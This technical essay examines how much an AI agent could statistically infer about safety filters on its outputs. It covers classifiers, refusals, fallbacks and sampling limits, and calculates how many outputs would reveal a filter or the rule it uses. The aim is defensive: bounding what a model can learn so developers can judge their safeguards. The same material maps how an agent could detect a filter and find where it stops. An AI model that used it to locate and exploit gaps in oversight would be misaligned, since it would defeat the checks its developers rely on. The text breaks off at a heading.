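# How much an AI can infer about filters on its own outputs

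## What it means for a filter to truncate an AI's actions

A language model gives a probability to each of many possible replies to a request, and the software around it draws one. An agent, which is a model that acts through tools such as a command line, likewise has some probability of running each possible command in a given situation. These probabilities are the model's action distribution. Developers often add a filter, meaning any layer outside the model that decides which of its outputs take effect or reach the user. When a filter removes outputs without leaving a trace, the remaining outputs are a skewed sample of the model's behaviour. Statisticians have studied such samples since the 1890s, and their methods limit what anyone, including the model, could infer about a filter from the outputs that got past it.

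The unfiltered distribution, P, is the AI's action distribution before filtering. The filtered distribution, Q, is the distribution of outputs that pass the filter. The blocked mass, α, is the probability under P that the filter blocks an output.

Suppose a coding agent with no filter has a 2% chance of deleting files without asking on each task. A filter blocks half of those deletions and nothing else, so α is 1%. Because the chance is the same for every task, the arithmetic is the same whether the filter drops a blocked task from the record or has the agent retry until an attempt passes.

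### Layers that act on a model's outputs

An output classifier is a model that evaluates another model's output. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents one that scores every token, the word or word fragment that a model produces at each step. An earlier system, Constitutional Classifiers, also scores token by token and stops the response once the estimated harm crosses a threshold. Many other classifiers evaluate only the finished text.

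A filter for an agent has to check actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier reviews riskier actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example close to the invented one, in which a user asked for a clean-up of old branches and the agent started deleting branches on the remote server. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and it blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test in which it stopped 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands. This is better than a filter that catches only half of its target, but real filters still miss some of what they should catch and block some harmless actions.

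Reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, has a cleaner version of the same arrangement. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) distinguish the agent's policy (its own action probabilities) from the "empirical policy" (the probabilities with which actions are actually carried out). The policy corresponds to P and the empirical policy to Q.

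Limits on sampling act earlier, before a token is generated. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) defines the common ones. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities sum to p, and min-p drops tokens that are far less likely than the top one, for instance less than a tenth as likely. Other tools mask any token that would break a required format, such as the grammar of a database query.

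A refusal can come from a classifier or from the model itself. *Handle streaming refusals*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, distinguishes the two. When a classifier steps in, the response ends with the stop code "refusal", and when the model declines, the response is ordinary text. Only the classifier's refusal is a filter at work. A refusal that the model writes is an output with its own probability under P. If training had taught the coding agent to ask first in half of the cases where it now deletes without asking, unasked deletion would have a probability of 1% under P, and α would be zero.

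### Truncation, censoring and editing

A filter truncates an AI's outputs when an observer sees neither the blocked outputs nor any sign that something was blocked. Under censoring, the outputs are also hidden, but the observer sees that a block took place. This difference heavily affects what the observer can learn. In *Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples*, Daskalakis, Gouleakis and colleagues (2018) explain that only a censored sample comes with the fraction of cases that are missing. They give the example of insurance. Clients rarely report losses smaller than their deductible, so the insurer usually does not learn that these losses happened (truncation). When a claim is at the policy limit, however, the insurer knows that the true loss was at least that large (censoring).

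A filter can instead edit the output by replacing or altering it, so the record contains text the model did not choose. For the coding agent, a filter might swap the delete command for one that moves the files to a recovery folder. The expected records over 10,000 tasks would be as follows.

| How the filter acts | Entries in the record | Unasked deletions | Visible blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | none |
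| Truncation | 9,900 | 100 (1.01%) | none |
| Censoring | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 100 |
| Editing | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | none, but 100 entries hold a substitute command |

Claude Code's auto mode is a case of censoring for the agent, which receives each denial, with a reason, as the result of its attempted action. Other products are harder to categorize because the same block can look different to different observers. When a classifier cuts off a response in Anthropic's interface, the developer receives the stop code, so the record is censored for the developer. In its documentation, Anthropic tells the developer to then reset the conversation, for instance by clearing its history. After that, the model's next call carries no trace of the block, so the record is truncated for the model. Anthropic also recommends passing refused requests to a second model. If the conversation later returns to the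 first model, it contains an answer that the first model never wrote, which is editing.

### From P to Q

If a filter has a fixed rule about what may pass, we can compute Q from P by setting the probability of each blocked output to zero, then dividing the remaining probabilities by 1 − α so that they again sum to one.

Q(x) = P(x) / (1 − α) if the filter permits x, and Q(x) = 0 if it does not.

Langlois and Everitt use this formula for constrained actions, and Daskalakis and colleagues use it for truncated bell curves. In the coding agent, the deletions that the filter permits have a total probability of 0.01 under P, which rises to 0.01/0.99, or about 1.01%. All other permitted outputs rise from 98% to about 98.99%. The filter changes P only by removing the blocked outputs and slightly raising the probability of every permitted output by the same factor, so the odds between any two permitted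 outputs stay the same.

Many filters have no fixed rule. They block at random, or by a score that varies from one run to the next. The selection function covers these cases: s(x) is the probability that the filter passes output x. The general formula is

Q(x) = s(x) P(x) / (1 − α), where 1 − α is the sum of s(y) P(y) over all outputs y.

If a filter blocks every action whose score is above a strict threshold, s is 1 below the threshold and 0 above it. Several different selection functions can block half of the deletions. Suppose half of the agent's unasked deletions fall inside the project folder and half outside. A filter that blocks each deletion with probability 0.5 has s = 0.5 for both kinds, and each kind then makes up about 0.5% of Q. A filter that blocks only deletions outside the folder leaves those inside at 1.01% and those outside at zero. The total is 1.01% either way, so an observer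 who counts deletions can tell these filters apart only by also noting whether each deletion was inside the folder.

The error rates of Claude Code's classifier can provide a more realistic s, although they come from a small sample of other tasks. With s = 0.17 for unasked deletions and 0.996 for everything else, α would be about 2.05%, and roughly a fifth of that would be harmless outputs blocked by mistake. The rate of unasked deletions in Q would fall to about 0.35%.

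Limits on single tokens do not fit the fixed-rule formula when the unit of interest is a whole response. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits. The rule permits 00000 and any string that starts with 1, which makes 17 permitted strings out of 32. If the model assigns all 32 equal probability, restricting and rescaling P gives each permitted string 1/17. A mask that works digit by digit allows both 0 and 1 at the start, so half of all runs begin with 0. The mask then forces every later digit in those runs to be 0, which gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. Masking therefore changes the relative odds of permitted outputs, which a filter on finished responses would preserve.

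### Galton's horses

The statistical problem dates from 1897, when Francis Galton, in *An examination into the registered speeds of American trotting horses*, tried to describe a population from a register that left out its slower members. A horse had to trot a mile in no more than 2 minutes 30 seconds to qualify, and nobody recorded the times or the number of horses that failed. Galton assumed that the times of all trotters followed a normal curve and fitted part of that curve to the times he had. According to *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, this was probably the first attempt to fit an incomplete series. For 982 records from 1893, he put the median at 2 minutes 26 seconds; more exact methods later gave a mean of 2 minutes 28 seconds.

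Galton knew the cutoff and assumed the shape of the curve. A model looking at its own filtered outputs may have neither advantage. Galton also discarded the times between 2:29 and 2:30, which did not match the rest, perhaps because owners saw no reason to push a horse to run faster than registration required. The entry rule may therefore have changed the behaviour it was selecting, and a filter can likewise change the behaviour of an agent that learns.

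### Tests and identifiability

A hypothesis test is a rule, fixed in advance, for choosing between two accounts of some data. The null hypothesis is the default account, here that no filter acts and the outputs come from P. The alternative is that they come from Q. The test can report a filter that does not exist (a false positive, or type I error) or miss one that does (a false negative, or type II error). Suppose an observer who knows P decides to report a filter if the coding agent makes no unasked deletions in 100 tasks. That happens by luck about 13% of the time without a filter and about 36% of the time with the filter, so the rule misses the filter in 64% of trials. A looser rule would miss the filter less often but raise more false alarms, and only more data can reduce both errors. De, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Low-Degree Truncation*, frame the problem this way, with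 P known and the set of permitted outputs unknown. They point out that the task makes sense only with some assumptions about the filter, since one that removes a tiny enough share of outputs can be arbitrarily hard to detect.

A quantity is identifiable when no two of its values could produce the same distribution of observed data, so unlimited data would determine it. In the coding agent's censored record, α is identifiable because the share of entries marked as blocked approaches 1% as the record grows. In the truncated record, α is not identifiable without outside knowledge of P, because an unfiltered agent that deletes on 1.01% of tasks would leave the same record.

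### Why a filter that judges content is the hard case

How badly missing data mislead depends on why they are missing. The statistician Donald Rubin devised the standard classification, which *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains with a weighing scale. If the scale's batteries run out, readings are missing completely at random, because every reading had the same chance of being lost. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and someone has recorded the surface each time, readings are missing at random, because losses are random within each type of surface. If it fails more often under heavy objects, readings are missing not at random, because the chance of losing a reading depends on the value that was lost.

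Each kind has a counterpart in the coding agent. A logging fault that loses one entry in a hundred, whatever the entry contains, leaves Q equal to P and the deletion rate at 2%. A filter that discards a tenth of all outputs at weekends, regardless of content, also does little harm if the observer knows the day of each task and treats weekends separately. The filter on deletions is like the scale that fails under heavy objects, because whether an output goes missing depends on whether it was a deletion nobody asked for, and the observer can't see that once the output is gone.

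Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes gaps in the data. For likelihood-based methods, the data must be missing at random, and the parameters of that process must be distinct from those the analyst wants to estimate. A filter that judges content normally breaks the first condition, and an observer who ignores the filter will mistake 1.01% for the agent's true rate of deletion. One exception is a filter that reads only the user's request and leaves the request in the record, because the data it removes are missing at random in Rubin's sense. Nabi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models*, add that when data are missing not at random, the quantities of interest are not identifiable without further assumptions.

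### What a developer needs to know

Some safeguards work only while the model is ignorant of them. If a developer assumes the coding agent can't learn that the filter never checks deletions inside the project folder, and it can, the developer has overestimated the filter. Langlois and Everitt describe how a learning agent might respond to limits on its actions by coming to prefer actions that do not trigger them, or by steering towards situations where they restrict it less. Some of the learning algorithms they analyse produce such behaviour, while others ignore the limits. Unless a filter works equally well against a fully informed model, a bound on what the model can infer is part of the case for trusting the filter.

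An agent that expects a filter to catch its mistakes may take less care than one that expects every command to run, so the 2% rate measured in a test may not hold in deployment. A bound on what the model could have learned about filters from its outputs only partly addresses this problem, because a model can also act on a belief about filters without evidence.

In both cases, "what the model knows about the filter" covers whether a filter exists, how much it blocks, and what it blocks. De and colleagues treat the first as a separate problem, more modest than learning the permitted set. Knowing how much a filter blocks is not enough to work out what it blocks, since an α of 1% fits both a filter that stops half of the unasked deletions and one that drops a random 1% of everything. The coding agent's developer probably has most reason to worry about the agent knowing what is blocked, because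 an agent that knows which deletions pass knows where the safeguard ends, while one that knows only that some filter exists has little to act on.

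## Recording what the model can observe

An assessment starts by listing the data that reach the model, because a filter can leave clear evidence in a developer's logs and none in the model's input. A language model keeps no record of what it has done. In the code in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the application stores the messages, adds each new one and sends the whole list with every call. The application can therefore drop or rewrite any turn before the model sees it again. Everything else the model knows comes from training, which may have included public pages about these filters.

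| Channel | What it can reveal about a filter | What to write down |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own turns | Which outputs passed | Which turns the application removes, shortens or replaces |
| Results of tool calls | Denials, warnings and errors | The exact text the model receives |
| Memory between sessions | Notes on earlier blocks or past behaviour | Who writes the notes, and what they leave out |
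| Logs | Blocks in any session, including those of other copies | Whether the model's tools can open them |
| Files and other lasting effects | Actions that took effect | What a new session can inspect |
| Later training | Patterns across many sessions | Which transcripts go into training, and whether they show blocks |

For a coding agent, tool results need the closest reading because several layers can add text to them. When Claude Code's auto mode denies an action, Anthropic also sends the agent an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. A separate check scans web pages and files for hidden instructions and adds a warning if it finds any. That warning is evidence of a filter on what the agent reads, but not evidence about the filter on its actions.

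Even a plain denial can have several causes. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a tool call passes through up to six steps, including the developer's own scripts, lists of forbidden calls and a final approval function. A general rule permitting shell commands does not approve commands that would delete critical folders. A developer can also hide a tool from the agent. The agent then never attempts the call, so no filter acts on it, and P itself is different.

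Logs are easy to overlook when listing what a model can observe. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect, the institute's tool for testing AI models, records which model produced each response when a second model takes over from the first. If a developer keeps such logs in a folder that the coding agent can open, they belong on the list, even if nobody expects the agent to look.

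### A refusal in Anthropic's interface

When a classifier blocks a response from Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, the application receives a "refusal" stop code. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the code usually comes with a category such as "cyber" or "bio" and a short explanation. If the classifier acted before any output, the response is empty. If it acted partway through a stream, the application already has some of the text, which Anthropic tells developers to discard. The model learns of these details only if the application includes them in a later call.

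After a refusal, the developer can clear the whole conversation history, or remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal. Anthropic warns that an application that does none of these will get more refusals. The choice determines what the model sees in the next call. Removing the turn leaves the earlier turns in place. If the developer rephrases it, the model sees no sign that the request is a second attempt. Clearing the history also removes the earlier outputs that passed, so the model loses more information.

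If the developer has enabled fallback to a second model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic runs the same request on that model within the same call. The response names the model that answered and contains a marker where the second model took over. On the next turn, the application must send the marker back in the same place, because the interface uses it to check the reasoning on either side. The documentation does not specify whether any trace of the marker reaches the model, so an assessor should treat it as a possible sign of a block until Anthropic or a test shows whether it does. Anthropic's client software, if the developer uses it for the retry, removes its own markers from later requests.

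Streaming also affects the record, so two applications could send the same request, have it blocked in the same way and end up with different histories. In a streamed response, the second model continues from the partial text, so one turn can contain words from two models. Without streaming, the interface leaves out the partial text and the second model starts over.

Users of Anthropic's own apps probably see more than the model does. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes a notice that the model has changed and a label on the response naming the model that answered. The conversation stays on the second model unless the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or send it to a less capable model. The classifiers also read memory, files and search results,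 so text the user never typed can cause a block. In an application built on the API, the user sees whatever the developer chooses to show.

### Other providers

OpenAI has a system close to the filter in the invented example. *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it has misread its instructions, for instance before destructive changes. If the monitor stops a conversation, the application receives an error, and the interface has no general way to resume. In the Responses interface, the monitor can stop conversations that use certain features for carrying context from one request to the next. For other Responses requests, it can only send alerts, so α is zero for that layer. It does not cover the Chat Completions interface.

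OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that in ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product, the user can read the monitor's findings and sometimes let a paused chat continue. In other cases, including some on mobile, the chat ends permanently. OpenAI also runs a separate check on risky requests and may hold back a response while the check runs. If the check fails, no text appears. The user may notice the wait, but the delay does not appear in the text of the conversation.

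Google's documentation is the most explicit about what the model can observe. *Safety and content filters*, which covers Google's cloud service, states that when a filter blocks a response, it clears the content and gives the model no feedback, while the application receives a code such as "SAFETY". Google's *Safety settings* covers another interface to the same family of models, where a blocked request returns an error without the blocked content. The adjustable filters in that interface are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, so an assessor should check that the filter under study is running.

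The same check matters on Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI models. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request goes through unfiltered if the filtering system is down or too slow, and the application can tell only from an error message in the filter's results. The model's record then mixes outputs from P with outputs from Q. Microsoft also lets an application request several outputs at once, and the filter may block one and pass the rest. If the application uses one of the others, it has resampled without telling the model.

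### What each response leaves in the context

The table below labels each filter response by what the model can observe in its next call. A single line of application code can change the label, so an assessor should read the messages the application actually sends.

| Filter response | What stays in the model's context | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, and the application removes the turn | Earlier turns only | Truncation |
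| Stop, and the application keeps the partial text | An unfinished answer | Censoring at best, since a length limit can leave the same trace |
| Stop, and the conversation ends | Nothing, because there is no next call | Truncation for the conversations that continue |
| Silent resampling | The attempt that passed | Truncation |
| Substitute text | Words that the model did not write, in its own turn | Editing |
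| Fallback to another model | The other model's answer, sometimes after partial text from the first | Editing |
| Tool error | The attempted action and the denial | Censoring, but with the blocked action still visible |

The tool error gives the model more information than the usual censored record, because the denied command stays in the context next to the denial. The coding agent can see which commands the filter blocked and how often.

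Substitute text can make a filter's refusal look like the model's own. The software company Pydantic gives a test example in which a filtered response contains the sentence "I cannot help with that" and a separate flag for the filter. If an application saves the sentence but drops the flag, the model could later mistake the refusal for its own and overestimate how often it refuses.

### When a block ends the conversation

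If every block ends the conversation, a model in a conversation that is still running has seen no blocks in it, whatever the block rate. Suppose 10,000 copies of the coding agent each start a session of 100 tasks, and any block ends the session. If α is 1%, about 3,660 sessions reach the end. If α is 5%, about 59 do. In both cases, the agents that finish have seen no blocks. The developer can estimate α from the sessions that stopped early, but an agent that is still working can't see those sessions.

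Given that the session is still running, the probability of a history without blocks is 1 for every value of α. The absence of blocks is therefore no evidence that the filter is lenient or missing. The outputs can still be informative because they follow Q. The agent's rate of unasked deletion is 1.01% in the sessions that continue, the same as if the filter silently dropped blocked outputs.

A long session is also weak evidence against a filter. Suppose every session would last 100 tasks if nothing stopped it, with one call to the model per task. Without a filter, 1% of all calls are for the hundredth task. With a filter and α at 1%, the share is about 0.58%, because many sessions end before then. A call for the hundredth task is therefore about 1.7 times as probable without the filter as with it. To use this evidence, an agent would need to know how long sessions normally last, and real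 sessions end for many reasons unrelated to filters.

OpenAI's stopped conversations fit this case well, except that some evidence can survive in the project's files after the conversation is gone. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so an action may finish before the monitor flags it, and OpenAI notes that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. An agent that starts a new session on the same project could find files missing and have no turn in its history that explains why.

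Anthropic's fallback can have nearly the same effect on the first model. For about an hour after a second model takes over, Anthropic sends requests in that conversation straight to the second model, as long as they allow a fallback. Most calls that reach the first model therefore come from conversations where no block has happened. But the routing is not guaranteed, so the first model may be called again at any time, with the second model's answer in its history.

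A filter can also end more than one conversation at once. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that a user or a whole organisation can temporarily lose access to a model after repeated suspicious activity. The model then stops receiving their requests, so the filter changes the mix of tasks the model receives as well as which outputs get through.

Claude Code's auto mode stops the agent after three denials in a row or twenty in total, then hands over to a person, or ends the process if the agent is running unattended. An unattended agent that is still running has therefore seen at most 19 denials, and never three in a row. This limit hardly matters for the invented agent, which would need about 2,000 tasks to collect twenty denials at an α of 1%. But if a filter blocked half of all actions at random, an agent would reach three denials in a row after 14 actions on average, and agents still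 running would tend to underestimate the block rate.

### Counting usable observations

The count should include only outputs that the filter could have blocked and that the model can still see. Many actions never reach a filter. In auto mode, for example, Anthropic allows file reads and edits inside the project folder without consulting the classifier. If 150 of an agent's 200 actions are of this kind, the session contains at most 50 observations of the classifier. The number falls further if the application replaces old turns with a summary, because a line such as "tidied the test folder" does not record whether the agent asked before deleting anything.

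Outputs in one context also depend on one another. An agent that has deleted files without asking and met no complaint may be more likely to do it again, and all the tasks in a session usually share one user and one project. Survey statisticians adjust for this kind of clustering with an effective sample size:

effective size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of outputs and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With 50 tasks and a ρ of 0.1, the session gives as much information as 50/5.9, or about 8.5, independent tasks. A longer session barely helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, or 10 here.

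That discount applies to an observer who compares the session with an average, such as the 2% rate of unasked deletion. An observer who knew the exact probability of each output, given everything that came before it, could count every output in full. A model probably doesn't know its own behaviour that precisely, so the discounted figure is better for a realistic estimate. An assessor who wants an upper limit on what the model could learn should still use the raw count of 50.

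Running many copies of a model does not give any one copy more outcomes to observe. If 1,000 copies of the coding agent each do 50 tasks in separate contexts, the developer can study 50,000 outcomes, including about 500 blocks, but each copy sees only its own 50 outcomes, with an average of 0.5 blocks. Visible blocks are also uncommon in real use. Anthropic reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at the company Gusto include a denial, so the agent sees none in roughly nine sessions out of ten.

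The count rises when something connects the copies. A shared log of all 1,000 sessions would give a single agent 50,000 observations, provided the log records what each agent did and the agent can read all of it. Messages between agents can also connect them. When a Claude Code agent hands part of its work to a second agent, a classifier reviews the second agent's actions. If the classifier finds a problem, Anthropic adds a warning to the results returned to the first agent, which then learns about a check on actions it didn't take.

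Memory lets a model use observations from earlier sessions, but only those its notes preserve. If the coding agent's notes from 20 earlier sessions of 50 tasks record the number of tasks and the number of unrequested deletions, it has 1,050 observations by the end of the current session. If the notes list only completed work, it has only the 50 from the current session.

Training can combine far more outputs than a single context can hold. Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval using real sessions from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data for training and analysis, so transcripts of filtered agents could plausibly end up in a later model's training data. The relevant count for that model is the number of outputs in its training data, even if no single context holds more than 50.

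## Calculating how many outputs would reveal a filter

After counting the usable outputs, an assessor can calculate the most that any observer could infer from them. The safest assumption is that the model's estimate of P is exact, since a limit that holds for an exact estimate also holds for a worse one. For now, we also assume that the outputs are independent and that α is the same for every task.

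### A limit on every test

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. If a filter follows a fixed rule, the distance between P and Q is exactly α. The event "the filter would block this output" has probability α under P and zero under Q, and no event has a larger gap because Q is lower than P only on the blocked outputs. *Testing Convex Truncation* (De, Nadimpalli and Servedio, 2024) uses the same identity for truncated bell curves. If the filter blocks at random, the distance can be smaller than α but never larger.

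By the formula for Q, a permitted output is 1/(1 − α) times as probable with the filter as without it, or about 1.01 times for the coding agent. No output can have a higher likelihood ratio in favour of the filter, even if the filter blocks at random, because the selection function is never above 1. Evidence for a filter therefore builds up slowly, but a single output that the filter would certainly have blocked has a ratio of zero and rules the filter out.

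To see what n outputs can reveal, consider an unfiltered agent. With probability (1 − α)^n, none of its n outputs is one that the filter would have blocked. Those runs have exactly the same distribution as the runs of a filtered agent, so a test that reports a filter in 80% of filtered runs must also report one in 80% of these unfiltered runs. This gives a limit for any test:

false-alarm rate ≥ (1 − α)^n × detection rate

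The detection rate, which statisticians call power, is the probability that the test reports a filter that exists. The miss rate is one minus the detection rate. Adding it to both sides, and noting that (1 − α)^n is at most 1, gives a simpler limit:

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ (1 − α)^n

A test that ignores the data and flips a coin has error rates that sum to 1, and no test does much better if (1 − α)^n is close to 1. Both limits also hold for a filter that blocks at random, because we can imagine making the filter's random choices for the unfiltered agent too and ignoring them.

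The two limits can differ widely. With α at 1% and 50 outputs, (1 − α)^n is about 0.605. The limit on the sum would allow a test with a 5% false-alarm rate to detect the filter 44% of the time, but the limit on the ratio allows only 8.3%. Shi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?*, study the full curve, known as the trade-off function, which gives the lowest possible miss rate for each false-alarm rate. For a fixed rule that the observer knows, the curve is a straight line from a miss rate of 1 with no false alarms to a miss rate of 0 with a false-alarm rate of (1 − α)^n. The sum of the errors reaches its minimum only at the end with no misses, so the ratio is more useful for assessing tests with few false alarms.

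### Numbers for a known rule

Suppose the coding agent knows that the filter, if there is one, blocks every unasked deletion outside the project folder and nothing else. These deletions make up 1% of its outputs under P. The best test is to report a filter if none has appeared in n outputs. This test never misses a filter, and its false-alarm rate is 0.99^n, which first falls below 5% at 299 outputs. If the blocked outputs make up a small fraction α of outputs under P, the number needed is about 3/α.

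The table below gives this number for several values of α. It also gives the highest possible detection rate, at a 5% false alarm rate, for an agent that can see one session of 50 tasks and for one whose notes bring the total to 1,050 tasks.

| Blocked mass (α) | Outputs for 5% false alarms and no misses | Highest detection rate, 50 outputs | Highest detection rate, 1,050 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
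| 5% | 59 | 65% | 100% |
| 1% | 299 | 8.3% | 100% |
| 0.4% | 748 | 6.1% | 100% |
| 0.03% | 9,985 | 5.1% | 6.9% |

A test that ignored the outputs and reported a filter 5% of the time would have a detection rate of 5%. At an α of 1%, the agent learns almost nothing from a single session, but good notes from 20 earlier sessions could be enough to show whether there is a filter. At 0.03%, the notes hardly help. The 0.4% row uses the share of ordinary actions that Claude Code's classifier blocked in Anthropic's test. If those mistaken blocks were silent, an agent that does nothing wrong could in principle notice even them, provided it knew which harmless actions the classifier tends to block.

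The formula can also be solved for α. If a developer wants to keep the chance of detection below 10% over 50 outputs, with a 5% false-alarm rate, α can be up to about 1.4%.

### Tasks with different blocked masses

In practice, α depends on the task. If each task has its own blocked mass, the power (1 − α)^n becomes a product with one factor per task:

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αₙ)

A task in which the filter has nothing to block contributes a factor of 1, so we can leave it out of the count. Suppose the agent deletes files without asking only during clean-up tasks, which are one task in ten, and α is 10% for those. Then 29 clean-up tasks bring the false-alarm rate below 5%, which would take about 290 tasks in all. Using the average α of 1% gives a similar total, 299.

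The average blocking rate always understates the evidence for a filter, and does so badly when blocking is concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose the filter blocks 99% of what the agent would do in one task out of a hundred, and the agent retries until an attempt passes. The average is still about 1%, but that one task can reveal the filter, because an unfiltered agent would have only a 1% chance of doing something the filter permits. An assessor should therefore look for the tasks with the highest α before relying on the average.

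The product also applies to outputs that depend on one another, provided each α is the blocked mass given everything that came before. If earlier outputs affect which tasks come later, the assessor needs to average the product over filtered runs.

### Limits on single tokens

Limits on sampling act at every token, so they can add many factors to the product within one response. If a limit cuts 5% of the probability at every position, 59 tokens, or about a short paragraph, are enough in principle to bring the false-alarm rate below 5%. A filter that acts on whole responses adds only one factor per response. At an α of 1%, 299 responses would be needed, which is about 150,000 tokens at 500 tokens per response.

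The same formula covers both cases. An unfiltered 59-token response has about a 95% chance of containing at least one token that the limit would have cut. The limit therefore has a blocked mass of about 95% when measured over whole responses, so one response is enough to detect it.

Top-p sampling is also easier to test for than a filter on content, because the tokens it removes at each position depend only on the model's own probabilities, P, and the value of p. An observer who knows P only has to guess p, and a single token outside the set that a guessed value permits rules out that value.

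With p at 0.95, top-p can cut at most 5% of the probability at each token, and in real text it cuts much less on average. If the model gives 99.99% probability to one token, such as the second half of a common name or the closing bracket in a line of code, top-p cuts only the remaining 0.01%. If nine positions in ten are like this and the tenth loses 4%, the number of tokens needed rises from 59 to about 720, and nearly all of the evidence comes from the uncertain positions.

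With masks that enforce a format, the evidence varies even more from one output to another. In the five-digit example from Özgü and colleagues, a string that starts with 1 gives no evidence, because the mask removes no options while the string is being generated. The string 00000, the only permitted one that starts with 0, is 16 times as probable with the mask as without it, because the mask doubles the probability of each of the last four digits. One output can therefore give as much evidence as hundreds of outputs from a filter with an α of 1%.

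### Counting deletions without knowing the rule

Suppose the coding agent knows only that it deletes files without asking on 2% of tasks. It suspects a filter but doesn't know which deletions the filter would block, so no single deletion can rule the filter out. It can still count its deletions, because the filter would lower the rate from 2% to 1.01%. The agent needs about 1,000 outputs to detect the filter 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate. Over 970 tasks, for example, it would expect about 19 deletions without the filter and 10 with it. If it reports a filter whenever it counts 12 or fewer, its false-alarm rate is about 4.9% and its detection rate is about 81%.

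The limit on the sum of the errors is far lower. A total error of 25% is possible after 138 outputs, but only if the observer knows the rule and accepts all of the error as false alarms. With false alarms held to 5%, the same observer needs 276 outputs for an 80% chance of detecting the filter. An observer who doesn't know which deletions the filter blocks therefore needs about three and a half times as many.

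The agent needs even more outputs if it counts a broader category. Suppose it tracks only commands that change files, which make up 20% of its outputs and include the deletions. The filter lowers this share from 20% to about 19.2%, and the agent would need about 15,000 outputs to detect the drop at the same error rates. The number needed depends on how closely the agent's categories match what the filter blocks. An agent that happens to count deletions outside the project folder separately would again need only a few hundred outputs.

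### Searching through a list of possible rules

An observer can also test for many possible rules at once. *Testing Junta Truncation* (He and Nadimpalli, 2023) analyses a test that reports a filter if at least one rule on a list would have passed every output seen so far. The test always detects a filter whose rule is on the list. If there is no filter, a rule that blocks at least a fraction α of outputs would pass all n outputs with probability at most (1 − α)^n. If the list has R such rules, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most R(1 − α)^n.

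The number of outputs needed grows slowly with the length of the list. If every rule blocks 1% of outputs, a list of 1,000 rules needs 986 outputs for a 5% false alarm rate, and a list of a million needs 1,673. Keeping the rule secret therefore helps a developer less than the number of possible rules might suggest, at least against an observer who can list and check all the plausible ones. The test requires a fixed rule. If the filter blocks half of all deletions at random, the outputs will eventually contradict every rule on the list, and the observer has to go back to counting.

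He and Nadimpalli apply the test to strings of random bits and a filter that depends on only a few of them (a junta). Suppose each output has 100 independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no, and the filter's rule depends on three of them. There are 161,700 ways to choose three features and 256 possible rules for each, or about 41 million rules. Any such rule that blocks anything blocks at least an eighth of all outputs, so 154 outputs are enough to detect the filter with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, compared with 23 for an observer who already knew the rule.

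He and Nadimpalli also prove that this dependence on the number of features can't be avoided, since any test needs a number of outputs at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of ways to choose the features. In the hard case, the filter passes an output only if an even number of the chosen features are "yes". Any smaller group of those features then looks exactly as it would without a filter, so the observer has to find the whole group. They take this as a sign that detecting such a filter requires learning which features it depends on.

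Checking every rule on a long list can take an impractical amount of computation. The other test checks whether all combinations of features within each group are still equally common. It runs much faster but needs more outputs when the filter reads very few features.

### Convex rules

An observer can't list every possible rule if the rule is a boundary that could lie anywhere in a continuous space. Theorists have studied this problem for outputs that consist of n numbers, each drawn independently from a standard bell curve, so n here is the number of dimensions, not the number of outputs. The filter passes only outputs inside an unknown convex set, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A ball, a box and the region on one side of a flat boundary are all convex. The smallest blocked mass that the test has to detect is ε.

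De and colleagues prove that n/ε² outputs, up to a constant factor, are enough to detect any such filter. If the set is symmetric about the origin, the test measures the average squared distance of the outputs from the origin. The filter removes more of the distant outputs, so this average falls. A set far to one side of the origin can raise the average, so the general test also checks whether the centre of the outputs has moved.

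Any test provably needs at least on the order of n/ε outputs. The hard case in the proof is a filter that removes extreme values in only one direction. An observer who knew the direction could look for values beyond the cutoff and would need about 3/ε outputs, but without knowing it, the observer has to search an n-dimensional space of possible directions.

*An Optimized Franz-Parisi Criterion and its Equivalence with SQ Lower Bounds* (2025) gives evidence that fast algorithms need close to n/ε² outputs for filters of the same one-direction kind. It finds this for algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages, a common way to model efficient methods. A slow search can succeed with little more than n/ε, which is far fewer when ε is small. For 100 dimensions and a blocked mass of 1%, n/ε² is a million outputs and n/ε is 10,000, leaving out the constants, while the observer who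 knows the rule needs 299.

*Gaussian Mean Testing under Truncation* (2025) studies the related problem of how many outputs it takes to detect a shift in the centre of a d-dimensional bell curve after a filter has removed some of the data. The number is of order √d if the observer knows the filter's rule, but can rise to order d if the observer doesn't. Without knowing the rule, no amount of data is enough once the filter removes enough relative to the size of the shift. This case is more relevant to a model that is unsure of P, because a filter and a small change in behaviour can leave the same record.

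### Polynomial rules

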